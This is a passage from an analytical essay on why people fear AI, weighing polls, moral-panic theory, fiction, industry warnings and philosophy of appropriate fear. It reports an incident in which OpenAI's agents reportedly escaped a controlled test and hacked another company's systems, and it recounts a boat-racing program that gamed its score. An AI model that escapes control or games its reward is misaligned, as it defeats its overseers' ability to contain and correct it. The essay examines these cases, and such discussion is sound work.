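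Anthropic points out that the most common worries all have a precedent in an earlier technology. Machines took jobs, smartphones made people dependent, and social media spread false stories. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI because it is new, since most of them worry that it will repeat familiar damage. However, the respondents chose from a list, so they may have recognised worries that they would not have thought of unaided.

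### Jobs and misuse

In 2026, the Pew Research Center, Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*) and Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*) each polled Americans on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. Gallup's report doesn't include the number who expect more jobs, but Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* does.

| Poll | Period | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Fewer jobs, previous poll |
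|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | none stated | 70% | 7% | 56% (April 2025) |
| Pew, June 2026 | next 20 years | 71% | 5% | 64% (2024) |
| Gallup, 2026 | next 10 years | 79% | 6% | 73% (2025) |

The questions differ, and Pew let people say they were not sure, so the gap between 71% and 79% means little. But all three polls found large majorities and more pessimism than before. Few other statements about the future of AI get this much public agreement.

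Fewer people are worried about losing their own jobs. Quinnipiac also asked employed Americans how concerned they were that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and 10% were very concerned, 20% somewhat concerned, and 48% not concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university, commented that people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but the answers are consistent. If everybody expected one job in ten to disappear, everybody would predict fewer jobs, and most people could still reasonably expect to keep theirs. The translator is among those worried about their own jobs. For most of the 70%, job loss is a definite harm that they expect to happen to someone else. They may worry about a daughter leaving school, or simply hold an opinion about the economy without worrying about it. The share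 of workers concerned about their own jobs has grown, though, from 21% a year earlier to 30%.

People also distinguish between what AI might do and what other people might do with it. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI harming people on its own. Similarly, in Anthropic's survey, more people worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". People who fear better-equipped criminals can say fairly precisely what they fear, because criminals are a known danger.

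The two polls make that order seem more stable than it is. In Pew's open answers, control came up more often than crime and other bad uses. But the themes overlap. Pew counted false information separately from bad uses, even though a person who spreads a fake video on purpose is misusing AI. "Control" also covers more than a program going rogue.

Some opposition to AI is about the data centres rather than the programs they run. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so the poll could not show whether people also dreaded the technology. Still, many people evidently object to data centres for the same reasons they would object to other industrial sites.

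### When people have only one word

British surveys seem to point the other way. For the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey that it repeats every year or so, thousands of adults who had heard of AI typed in one word that best represented how they felt about it. In August 2023 "scary" was by far the most common, with 423 of 3,453 valid answers. "Worry" came second with 240, and words for being unsure or not knowing came third with 209. "Excited" and "good" reached 53 each. When the UK government repeated the question in the summer of 2024, "scary" and "worried" led again. As shares of all valid answers, the counts look like this:

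| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Worried | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Unsure | – | 6% | 5% |
| Robot | 7% | 4% | 3% |

None of the leading words names a harm, but the question asked how people *feel* and allowed only one word. The answers therefore don't show that people's first response to AI is a mood and that they add the details later. A woman who expects her employer to replace her with software next year can't put that into a word, and "redundancy" wouldn't answer the question. She would write "scary", and so would the retired nurse.

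Answers in the same 2023 survey depended heavily on the question. Later in the questionnaire, respondents chose up to three of the greatest risks from a list. Job displacement came first with 45%, followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving with 35% and humans losing control of AI with 34%. The same people had described their feelings only minutes earlier, but the two sets of answers aren't quite comparable because respondents wrote the feelings themselves and chose the harms from a list. It would be better to ask everyone who typed "scary" to explain why in their own words, and count how many could.

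Calling AI "scary" doesn't always mean expecting it to be bad for society. Of the 423 people who used the word in 2023, 140 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 53 expected a positive one, and more than half were in neither group. In 2024, "scary", "worried" and "concerned" together made up only about 27% of the answers.

The changes over time also do not support the view that people fear AI mainly because it is unknown. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, "unsure" became slightly less common, while "scary" and "worried" became more common. If not knowing were the main source of the fear, we would expect these words to rise and fall together. Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and the people who feel unsure may not be the ones who feel afraid, but the figures are consistent with people becoming clearer about what they dislike. "Robot" also became less common, and the UK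 government suggests that people now think less of science fiction and more of chatbots.

In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of American respondents, and 48% of those who use AI daily, said they were worried about it. The share who said they were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger usually has a known target and cause, so the increase suggests that a growing minority has a grievance it could state, though the survey question doesn't identify it.

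### Whether the reasons come after the feeling

One objection to all evidence of this kind is that people might feel uneasy about AI for reasons they are not aware of, and then mention jobs or fake videos because these are in the news and sound respectable. The harms they mention could be real and still not be what made them uneasy. Pew's respondents had already rated the risks as high when Pew asked them why, so they had a rating to justify.

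Some survey results fit this suspicion. In Anthropic's American survey, about a fifth of respondents who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it. 70% of people who never use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. In CBS's poll, people who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, as one would expect if a single attitude lay behind many separate concerns.

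These results have other explanations. A teacher who hardly uses AI herself may worry about her pupils becoming cognitively dependent on it. Someone who fears becoming dependent also has a good reason to avoid AI, which would explain why she wouldn't miss it. Daily users may have learnt what the programs can't do, or may just like new technology.

People's reasons for worrying also vary with their circumstances, whereas reasons that only rationalized a feeling should be much the same for everybody. Americans with postgraduate degrees are nearly ten percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than those with a high school education or less, and Anthropic notes that their work overlaps more with what AI does. In the interviews with Claude users, nearly half of the lawyers mentioned unreliable answers they had encountered themselves. But circumstances do not explain everything, since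 worry about displacement in the same interviews was spread fairly evenly across types of work. One would expect a plumber to worry less than a copywriter.

The objection is harder to apply to people who like AI, because they have no bad feeling to justify. Most of the Claude users who viewed AI positively must still have named at least one concern, since only 11% of all respondents had none. Those who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic remarks that one might have expected them to defend that use instead. The interviewer asked everyone for drawbacks, and polite people will name one, but that doesn't explain why they so often named a drawback of the thing they liked.

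An experiment in the 2023 British survey comes closer to a direct test. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary uses of AI, such as detecting cancer in X-rays or marking homework, each described with a benefit and a risk. Half the respondents also saw a safeguard against each risk. Among those who didn't, the possible theft of personal information put people off more than any other risk. It put people off less when the description promised steps to keep the information secure. If people had named the risk only to justify a general unease, a remedy for that one risk should have made little difference. People were slightly *more* likely to choose a use when the risk was that the AI's decisions would be difficult to understand, which probably means only that they minded this less than the other risks. The experiment measured preferences rather than fear, and the AI's purpose affected choices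 more than twice as much as the risks did, but people did respond to specific dangers.

A harm can also be the real reason for someone's unease even if the unease came first. Somebody who walks into a kitchen and feels that something is wrong may look around and find that the gas is on, and turning it off will make him feel better. The objection is therefore strongest against people who would stay uneasy if the harm they name were ruled out, and would look for another. Polls that ask for a reason only once can't identify these people.

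### Loss of control

Answers about control do not fit neatly into either description. A man in his sixties, whose answer Pew published, wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI and that the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes (both positive and negative)". He gives a precise cause, that laws take years while AI develops quickly, but the only result he mentions is an upheaval that could affect every member of society. He has not named a harm by a strict definition, but he has named a cause, whereas the retired nurse can give neither a cause nor a result.

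A person can reasonably fear losing control of AI without being able to say what harm would follow. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill can't say what the car will hit, but few people would call his fear vague. AI is a harder case because the driver can tell that his brakes have failed, whereas people disagree about whether anyone is losing control of AI and how they would notice.

The word also covers very different things. Under loss of autonomy, Anthropic quotes a student in Japan who described a definite, private harm: feeling that Claude was drawing the line between the two of them, and that even what the student had just said did not feel like a personal opinion. An Australian marketer asked, "How do you develop something responsibly when you have yet to understand its capabilities?" This is almost purely fear of the unknown, but Anthropic filed it under laws and oversight in the table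 of concerns. The smallest category, existential risk, includes people who expect uncontrollable AI to end in human extinction, a fear that some AI researchers share. These respondents are often vague about the steps, like the student who had read about loss of control and unlike the man in Pew's survey, who is precise.

The word "control" covers so much that people can agree on it without having the same harm in mind, or any specific harm. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent "serious harm to society", according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing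 enough*. A respondent could share that worry while thinking of fraud, mass unemployment, or nothing in particular.

An interviewer could separate many of these people by following up "we might lose control" with "And what would happen then?" By the autumn of 2026, at least the first part of that question had become easier to answer. Over the summer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. It said that neither company had known at first. Pew's respondents gave their answers before this happened and had no such case to point to. People who now say that AI might escape human control can describe a time when some of it did, for a while, though they still can't tell from that what a more capable system would do once it was out.

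## The view that fiction, the media and the AI industry produce the fear

The public learned from OpenAI and reporters that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test. People learn about most AI this way, apart from the chatbots they use themselves. Some critics think such accounts frighten people more than the technology does, though they disagree about whose accounts matter. Many of them see a cycle of alarm that starts again with every new technology. Others blame old stories about machines that rebel, or companies that gain when their products sound dangerous.

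### Moral panics and technopanics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the classic description of a moral panic in 1972, in a book about the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside fights had caused an outcry. In a moral panic, people come to see a condition, event or group as a threat to their society's values. The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Afterwards people may forget the panic, or it may leave lasting changes in the law.

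The American policy researcher Adam Thierer applied the idea to technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He uses "technopanic" for an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. Dime novels, comic books, films and video games all provoked such reactions. In his view every technopanic depends on *threat inflation*, a term from foreign policy research for attempts by elites to create concern about a threat that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify".

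The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asks why panics about new technologies keep recurring. One of her examples is radio. Americans owned about 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be very pleased to see a child listen to a radio play instead of using a phone.

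Orben's cycle has four stages. First, a technology becomes popular and people connect it with a social change that already troubles them. Second, politicians take up the worry, which lets them appear as defenders of children, and leave scientists to find an answer. Third, the scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new one harms children in general. They are slow to reach the better question of which children it affects, and through what content. Fourth, by the time they have useful answers, a newer technology has caught the public's attention and the work starts over.

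In an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen (2023) described warnings about AI as a moral panic and complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" in the public conversation. He argued that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a panic in which people convince one another that it will destroy the world or society. He called such panics inherently irrational because they inflate what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) likewise called 2023 and the first months of 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI.

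Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes (reproduced in bakingpixel's *a16z*, 2023, a blog post about his essay). The history of panics therefore cannot show that AI is safe, and he needs a separate argument for that. Part of his argument is that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. The escape of OpenAI's agents has made that general claim harder to defend.

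Orben's cycle supports him less than it may seem to. In her account, people moved on from old worries because something newer came along. She does not say that research has proved those worries false, and she holds that evidence never calmed anyone. During the alarm over television, an American task force called violent programmes a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. If worries end because people lose interest, the end of a worry does not show whether it was justified.

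### Where AI departs from the pattern

Some worry about AI closely fits Orben's pattern. A schoolteacher told Pew that children would lose their curiosity, and philosophers in ancient Greece expected writing to do similar damage.

Other features of moral panics fit the fear of AI badly. Orben notes that moral panics are mostly about groups with little power, such as children, women or immigrants, and that the people who raise the alarm seldom expect to be harmed themselves. In Pew's polls, however, young adults have become more concerned about AI since 2023, while overall concern has stayed level. In a typical technopanic, their parents would be the worried ones. American workers have also become more concerned about their own jobs. And people who think AI may cause human extinction presumably think it could kill them too.

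Orben also describes a technology panic as a time of intense worry among the general population. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American registered voters from around the beginning of June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction cared more about at least two other issues. Political scientists distinguish what people believe about an issue from its *salience*, how high it ranks among the things they care about, and AI's salience was very low for a panic. The poll came before the most alarming news of the summer, so AI's salience may have risen since.

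A defender of the panic view could answer that Cohen's description is mostly about editors, politicians and experts, who can become alarmed about a danger while ordinary voters think about food prices. A headline from September 2026 shows how this might happen. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a poll in which most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. But the poll measured belief rather than terror, and in June's figures most of the people with the gloomiest beliefs were not frightened enough to rank the issue highly. Still, the more the panic is limited to journalists and politicians, the less it explains why so many other people tell pollsters they are worried.

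### Concern out of proportion

Thierer writes that an effort to demonise a technology and then to control it is "what really defines a true panic". But that definition also fits the campaigners against asbestos, who called it deadly and demanded a ban, and were right. In a panic, unlike a justified warning, the concern is out of proportion to the danger, so threat inflation matters more to Thierer's case than the demand for laws does.

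Anyone who calls fear of AI a panic therefore needs an estimate of the danger to compare it with. Such an estimate is possible for some harms. If people came to believe that criminals clone most families' voices every year, police records of fraud could show that they were wrong, and by roughly how much. There are no such records for extinction. A review summarised by Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It found a fragmented debate full of bold claims, often with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. The review recommends paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and institutions build AI into society.

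This is a serious criticism of the literature, but it does not show that the danger is small. A house buyer who learns that the surveyor's report on subsidence was guesswork has lost a reason to think the house will sink, but has no new reason to think it won't. If nobody has a good estimate of the risk, nobody can say how much the public overestimates it. The critics could more easily defend the narrower claim that campaigners sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

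People who hold the panic view have no estimate to cite, so they have to rely on history. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint on technophobia among psychologists, makes the strongest such claim, that history has repeatedly shown early concerns about a technology to be "overinflated and then inaccurate" once most people use it. An essay in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists the weavers who smashed mechanical looms, the customers who exaggerated the dangers of electricity, and the workers who expected robots to replace them in the 1960s. It adds that people have long used various forms of AI and that the harm they feared has not yet come.

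This inference has several problems, one of which is how people put such lists together. Andreessen refers his readers to Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. Such collections are entertaining because the alarms in them look foolish now. Alarms that came true aren't entertaining, so they end up in histories of medicine or industry instead. To find out how often early warnings prove wrong, a historian would have to collect all the warnings from some period before knowing how each turned out.

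Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. Electric current can kill, but it kills rather few people, partly because engineers who took the danger seriously invented fuses and insulation, and governments wrote rules for wiring. Listing electricity as a false alarm ignores how the warnings helped prevent deaths.

Some early warnings were right. In the 1920s public-health doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison people who breathed the fumes. The companies that sold leaded petrol disagreed, it came into everyday use, and most countries took many decades to phase it out. The INSEAD essay's example of the weavers also partly supports the fear. The essay allows for "initial dislocation and hardships" before the benefits arrived, and a weaver who lost his living had feared exactly that. To put the fear in perspective, Wladawsky-Berger suggests that AI may shift jobs on the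 scale of the earlier moves out of agriculture and manufacturing. But those moves happened, so people who had predicted that farm work would disappear were not panicking.

Even a fair count of past warnings would give only rough odds that a new one is right. A warning that is probably false can still be worth checking, which is why people check a kitchen smoke alarm even though toast usually sets it off. The record is also less informative when the cases differ. Orben, who argues that researchers should learn more from earlier technologies, nevertheless says that the past is often too different from the future to predict accurately what a new technology will do. She also describes the philosopher David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are visible, so much else depends on it that controlling it has become slow and expensive, as with lead in petrol. This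 makes waiting for proof risky. The history of panics is a good reason to treat widespread fear as weak evidence of danger, but it can't establish that this particular danger is unreal.

### Stories of machines that turn on their makers

Another explanation traces the fear to how people imagine AI. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel, for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. He thought this fear was misplaced because engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they do into other machines, and he wrote many of his stories on that assumption.

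The INSEAD essay similarly says that science fiction writers had long prepared people to fear AI, and that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* helped turn it into the new bogeyman, a figure that stands for people's fear of the unknown. An Asia Times opinion piece says that the runaway algorithm and the machine that plots against its creators have taken hold of the Western imagination, largely because of 1980s science fiction. Andreessen also dismisses the idea of robots that come to life and decide to murder everyone "like you see in the movies".

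Some scholars look for older sources of the fear. *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* discusses the researcher Kanta Dihal's work on the habit of imagining intelligent machines as slaves. In such stories the machines are tools and so less than human, but they are also cleverer and stronger than their owners, who depend on them and fear a revolt. Since slaves have reasons to rebel, this habit would explain why the machines in the popular image of AI so often seem to resent people, even though nothing about a program that sorts X-rays suggests resentment.

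Films clearly give people images of AI. Theusch, the truck driver, brought up *The Terminator*, and the report of his interview mentions no prompting. It is much less clear that films cause the fear. The three films date from 1968, 1984 and 1999, while concern in the United States jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Films that had been around for decades cannot by themselves explain that jump, although they may explain the form the fear took once chatbots had made AI a topic of conversation.

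People's answers also suggest that fiction explains only part of the fear. In the British surveys, "robot" became a less common answer while "scary" became more common. If films were driving the fear, one would expect the two to rise together. The most common worry in Pew's open answers was that people will become lazier and less able to think, which is an unlikely subject for a thriller. In a Quinnipiac University poll published at the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Fiction probably has most to do with the fear of a machine takeover, which is only one part of what troubles people, and a small part among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed.

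Comparing countries could test the explanation further, but a difference in dread wouldn't be enough to show that stories cause it. If people in some Asian countries turned out to feel less dread than Americans do, the difference could just as well come from what people in each country expect AI to do for their incomes. Audiences in those countries have also watched many of the same Hollywood films. A researcher would have to show that people who saw more of these films, or who grew up with fewer friendly robots in local stories, are more afraid than their neighbours.

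The fear may also produce the stories. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) draws on a theory from literary studies that a culture's monsters embody its existing anxieties and desires. On this theory, films such as *I, Robot*, in which machines that have protected people turn against them, express fears about losing work and independence that audiences already had. This reading is hard to test, since almost any monster can stand for almost any anxiety, but the claim that the films came first is at least as hard to test. Both may be true, since each generation's films may pass on the fears of the one before.

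Even a fear that came entirely from a film could be justified. A child who has never seen a riptide may learn from a film that the sea can carry swimmers away, which is true even if the film's plot is invented. The INSEAD essay concludes too quickly from the origin of the fear that it rests on misconceptions.

When films mislead people, they may do so by giving them the wrong picture of the danger. The student's fear of loss of control does not depend on machines hating anyone. But somebody thinking of *The Terminator* may watch for an angry robot and ignore a program that sends e-mails. He may also decide that the whole subject is science fiction and stop listening, in which case the films have made him less afraid.

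### Companies that warn about their own products

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and turns them into warnings. For example, a company boasts that its software can read customers' minds and make them buy things, and a critic warns that it threatens free will. Neither has checked whether the software works, and the critic's warning helps to advertise it.

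Leaders of AI companies often issue the warnings themselves, which strengthens the suspicion that the industry produces the fear. An executive who says his next model may be too dangerous to release also implies that it is extremely powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. He attributes this partly to vague basic assumptions and the worldviews of those involved, and partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI.

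SiliconANGLE (2023) also reports a more specific accusation from Andreessen. He divides those who spread alarm about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while the bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. In AI, he argues, the Baptists believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are companies that want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025.

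The same reasoning applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. The newsletter Disconnect points out that Andreessen's firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrencies, and presents his enthusiasm for AI as a new story to promote after the crypto boom collapsed. An investor in AI start-ups loses money if the public wants strict rules. But if a financial interest were enough to discredit a statement about AI, we would have to dismiss most of the people who make such statements.

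The public is less suspicious than these critics. In mid-September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for slower development of advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the call. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, or about two-thirds in the poll's summary. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

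The poll also asked about AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore calls this second group a loud minority and says the public is largely "buying" what the leaders say.

The figures don't show that companies produced the fear, though they are compatible with that idea, because a warning is more likely to frighten people who trust the person giving it. The poll was taken only once, right after a week of alarming news, so there are no earlier answers from the same people to compare. The word "could" also covers very different beliefs, since someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely that it will.

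The poll limits how much this explanation can cover. If 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, then at least 13% of respondents saw the risk without being convinced of the leaders' sincerity. Some of them may have got the idea from the companies anyway, as people remember an advertisement they distrust. Others must have got it elsewhere. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, which sells no AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The jump in concern that year is also hard to interpret because people were hearing public warnings and trying ChatGPT for the first time in the same months. Only experiments that show a warning to some people and not to others can separate such causes.

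If the warnings are advertising, they have had at least one poor result. In the same poll, 48% of Americans said that AI was already good enough and that its makers should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. A cynic can reply that the warnings are aimed at investors and business customers rather than the public, or that a company in the lead has no reason to oppose a pause. The problem with the second reply is that it makes a call to speed up and a call to slow down equally good evidence of greed.

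Some people who warn about AI also have nothing to sell. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. His accusation hurts the company, but it supports the view that the company's warnings are sincere. Many of the worries people report have no use as publicity. No company gains by spreading the idea that its chatbot makes things up, the most common complaint among the Claude users.

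Sincerity and profit can go together. An executive may worry about what his company is building and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Rules that he supports for honest reasons may still keep out his competitors. Safety certification for aircraft makes it very hard for new manufacturers to enter the market, and the established ones surely know this, but few passengers would give it up for that reason. Deciding whether a rule for AI is worth having requires weighing what it prevents against the burdens it imposes, even when it is clear who profits from it.

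## The view that fear fits a danger nobody can yet describe

Some of the engineers who build AI say it frightens them because they don't understand it well enough, so they share the neighbour's doubt that engineers know what they are making. Carleton and the risk researchers ask whether missing information makes people afraid. People who hold the view in this section argue that it should, at least with a technology this powerful, and that someone who feels calm has misjudged the situation.

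### Clark's case for appropriate fear

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, published his talk "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He recalls that as a child he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom until he switched on the light and saw a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have switched on the light and found real creatures, and some want to switch it off and go back to sleep.

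Clark also has arguments that do not depend on this image. He says developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the starting conditions and get something too complicated for anyone to have planned, and larger systems show traits that nobody can fully explain. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed many more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. Clark finds it scary that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside the program, and says it makes no difference to him whether it is really self-aware.

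Clark's best example is from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI and wrote about a program whose goal was a high score in a boat-racing game. The boat circled in the middle of the course instead of finishing the race, repeatedly hitting the same high-score barrel, bouncing into walls and setting itself on fire. Clark thinks a chatbot has the same problem if its training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful.

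The boat example shows that people can expect trouble without being able to describe it, just as a teacher who leaves thirty small children alone with pots of paint can expect a mess without knowing where it will be. A program that pursues a target slightly different from what its makers want will probably do something they don't want, and a more capable program will find more ways to do so.

Other steps in Clark's argument are weaker. He observes that AI already writes parts of the code for its successors, and asks whether he can rule out that a future system will want to influence how people design the next one. He can't, but that alone is not enough reason to fear it. He also says that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose, which assumes that the creature is real, the very point he is trying to show. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*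 takes the opposite position, treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI will bring surprises, as new medicines do, without thinking of it as a creature.

Clark urges people to go beyond a nameless fear by telling AI companies what makes them anxious and forcing the companies to publish information about it, such as economic data for those who worry about jobs. He also describes a nightmare in which a relative of his wife was stuck in traffic behind a car that would not move. The relative honked and screamed, knowing that it was a robot car and that nothing would help. The dream is more about helplessness than the unknown. Dread was also associated with a lack of control in Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings.

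The day after the essay appeared, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Bloomberg reported (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Sacks also mainly blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the Trump administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

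Sacks's accusation is about Clark's motives. If it is true, listeners should trust Clark less about what he sees inside Anthropic, which most of them cannot check for themselves. But it would not show that anyone understands these systems better than Clark admits. To show that the fear is inappropriate, Sacks would have to argue that the systems are predictable or that their unpredictability is harmless.

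### When an emotion fits

"Appropriate" can mean several things. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel. Fear presents something as dangerous, so it fits if the thing really is. A climber's fear on a narrow ledge fits, even though it makes her legs shake when she needs them steady. If parents invent a monster to keep their son away from a pond, his fear of the monster is useful but does not fit.

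People who argue about fear of AI often confuse whether the fear fits the danger with whether it is useful. Showing that fear paralyses people, or that it leads them to demand sensible laws, doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Whether fear fits also depends on how strong it is. A little fear of a wasp may fit the danger, for example, while terror would not.

It is less obvious whether fear can fit a danger that nobody can describe. Suppose a woman finds a wild mushroom she can't identify. She doesn't know what poison it might contain or what the poison would do to her, but she is right to be wary of eating it. If the mushroom turns out to be harmless, we can say that her fear did not fit, though she had good grounds for it. Most arguments about AI are about whether people have good grounds for fear, since nobody can yet check how AI will turn out.

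Her fear is justified partly because she knows that some wild mushrooms kill people. An unlabelled jar in her own kitchen may be just as hard to identify, but it gives her no reason for fear. So ignorance alone does not justify fear. She also needs a reason to think that serious harm is possible, and the boat and the growing power of AI are meant to give Clark that reason. People who see AI as a normal technology think it is more like the jar, or at least like a mushroom that someone can test before anyone eats it.

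In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", the use of fear as a means of discovery. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas thought modern technology has worldwide effects that build up and cannot be undone, while it tempts people to feel both all-powerful and innocent. Jonas argued that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they do want, so moral philosophy "must consult our fears prior to our wishes". For example, someone may realise how much she values the village library only when she hears that it might close.

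People who use fear in this way can learn what they value, but not how likely they are to lose it. The schoolteacher who told Pew that children would lose their curiosity evidently values curiosity, and would value it even if AI made children more curious. Jonas would not have been content with the retired nurse's diffuse dread, either. He thought people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology, including those on people not yet born, and to let themselves feel something about what they imagine.

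To get from fear to caution, Jonas adds the principle that the bad prognosis takes priority over the good one. He argues that humanity's existence comes before everything else, because without human beings there would be no responsibility in the world. Nobody may therefore gamble with everyone's existence, though a person may gamble with her own savings.

Jonas also answered people who point to past false alarms. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well. His argument is fair where people acted on the warning, as engineers did with electricity. But the doom would also have failed to come if the prophet had been wrong, so Jonas's defenders have to show in each case that the warning made a difference.

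### Ellsberg's urn

A more modest defence of fear is that reasonable people avoid unknown odds even when humanity's existence is not at stake. The usual evidence is a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
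|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | – | – | 1/3 |
| B | – | $100 | – | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | – | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | – | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Each choice seems sensible by itself, but no estimate of *b*, the probability of drawing a black ball, can explain both. Someone who prefers A to B because she thinks it gives her a better chance must believe that *b* is less than 1/3. Bet C wins unless the ball is black, so its chance is 1 − *b*. If she prefers D because 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, she must believe that *b* is more than 1/3. People seem to be avoiding the bets with unknown odds, whichever colour those bets are on, and economists call this ambiguity aversion.

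Whether it is rational is disputed. According to the statistician Leonard Savage, a rational person acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event. She also ignores any outcome in which her options pay the same. Yellow pays nothing under both A and B, and $100 under both C and D, so it shouldn't affect either choice. If you cover the yellow column in the table, A is identical to C, and B to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

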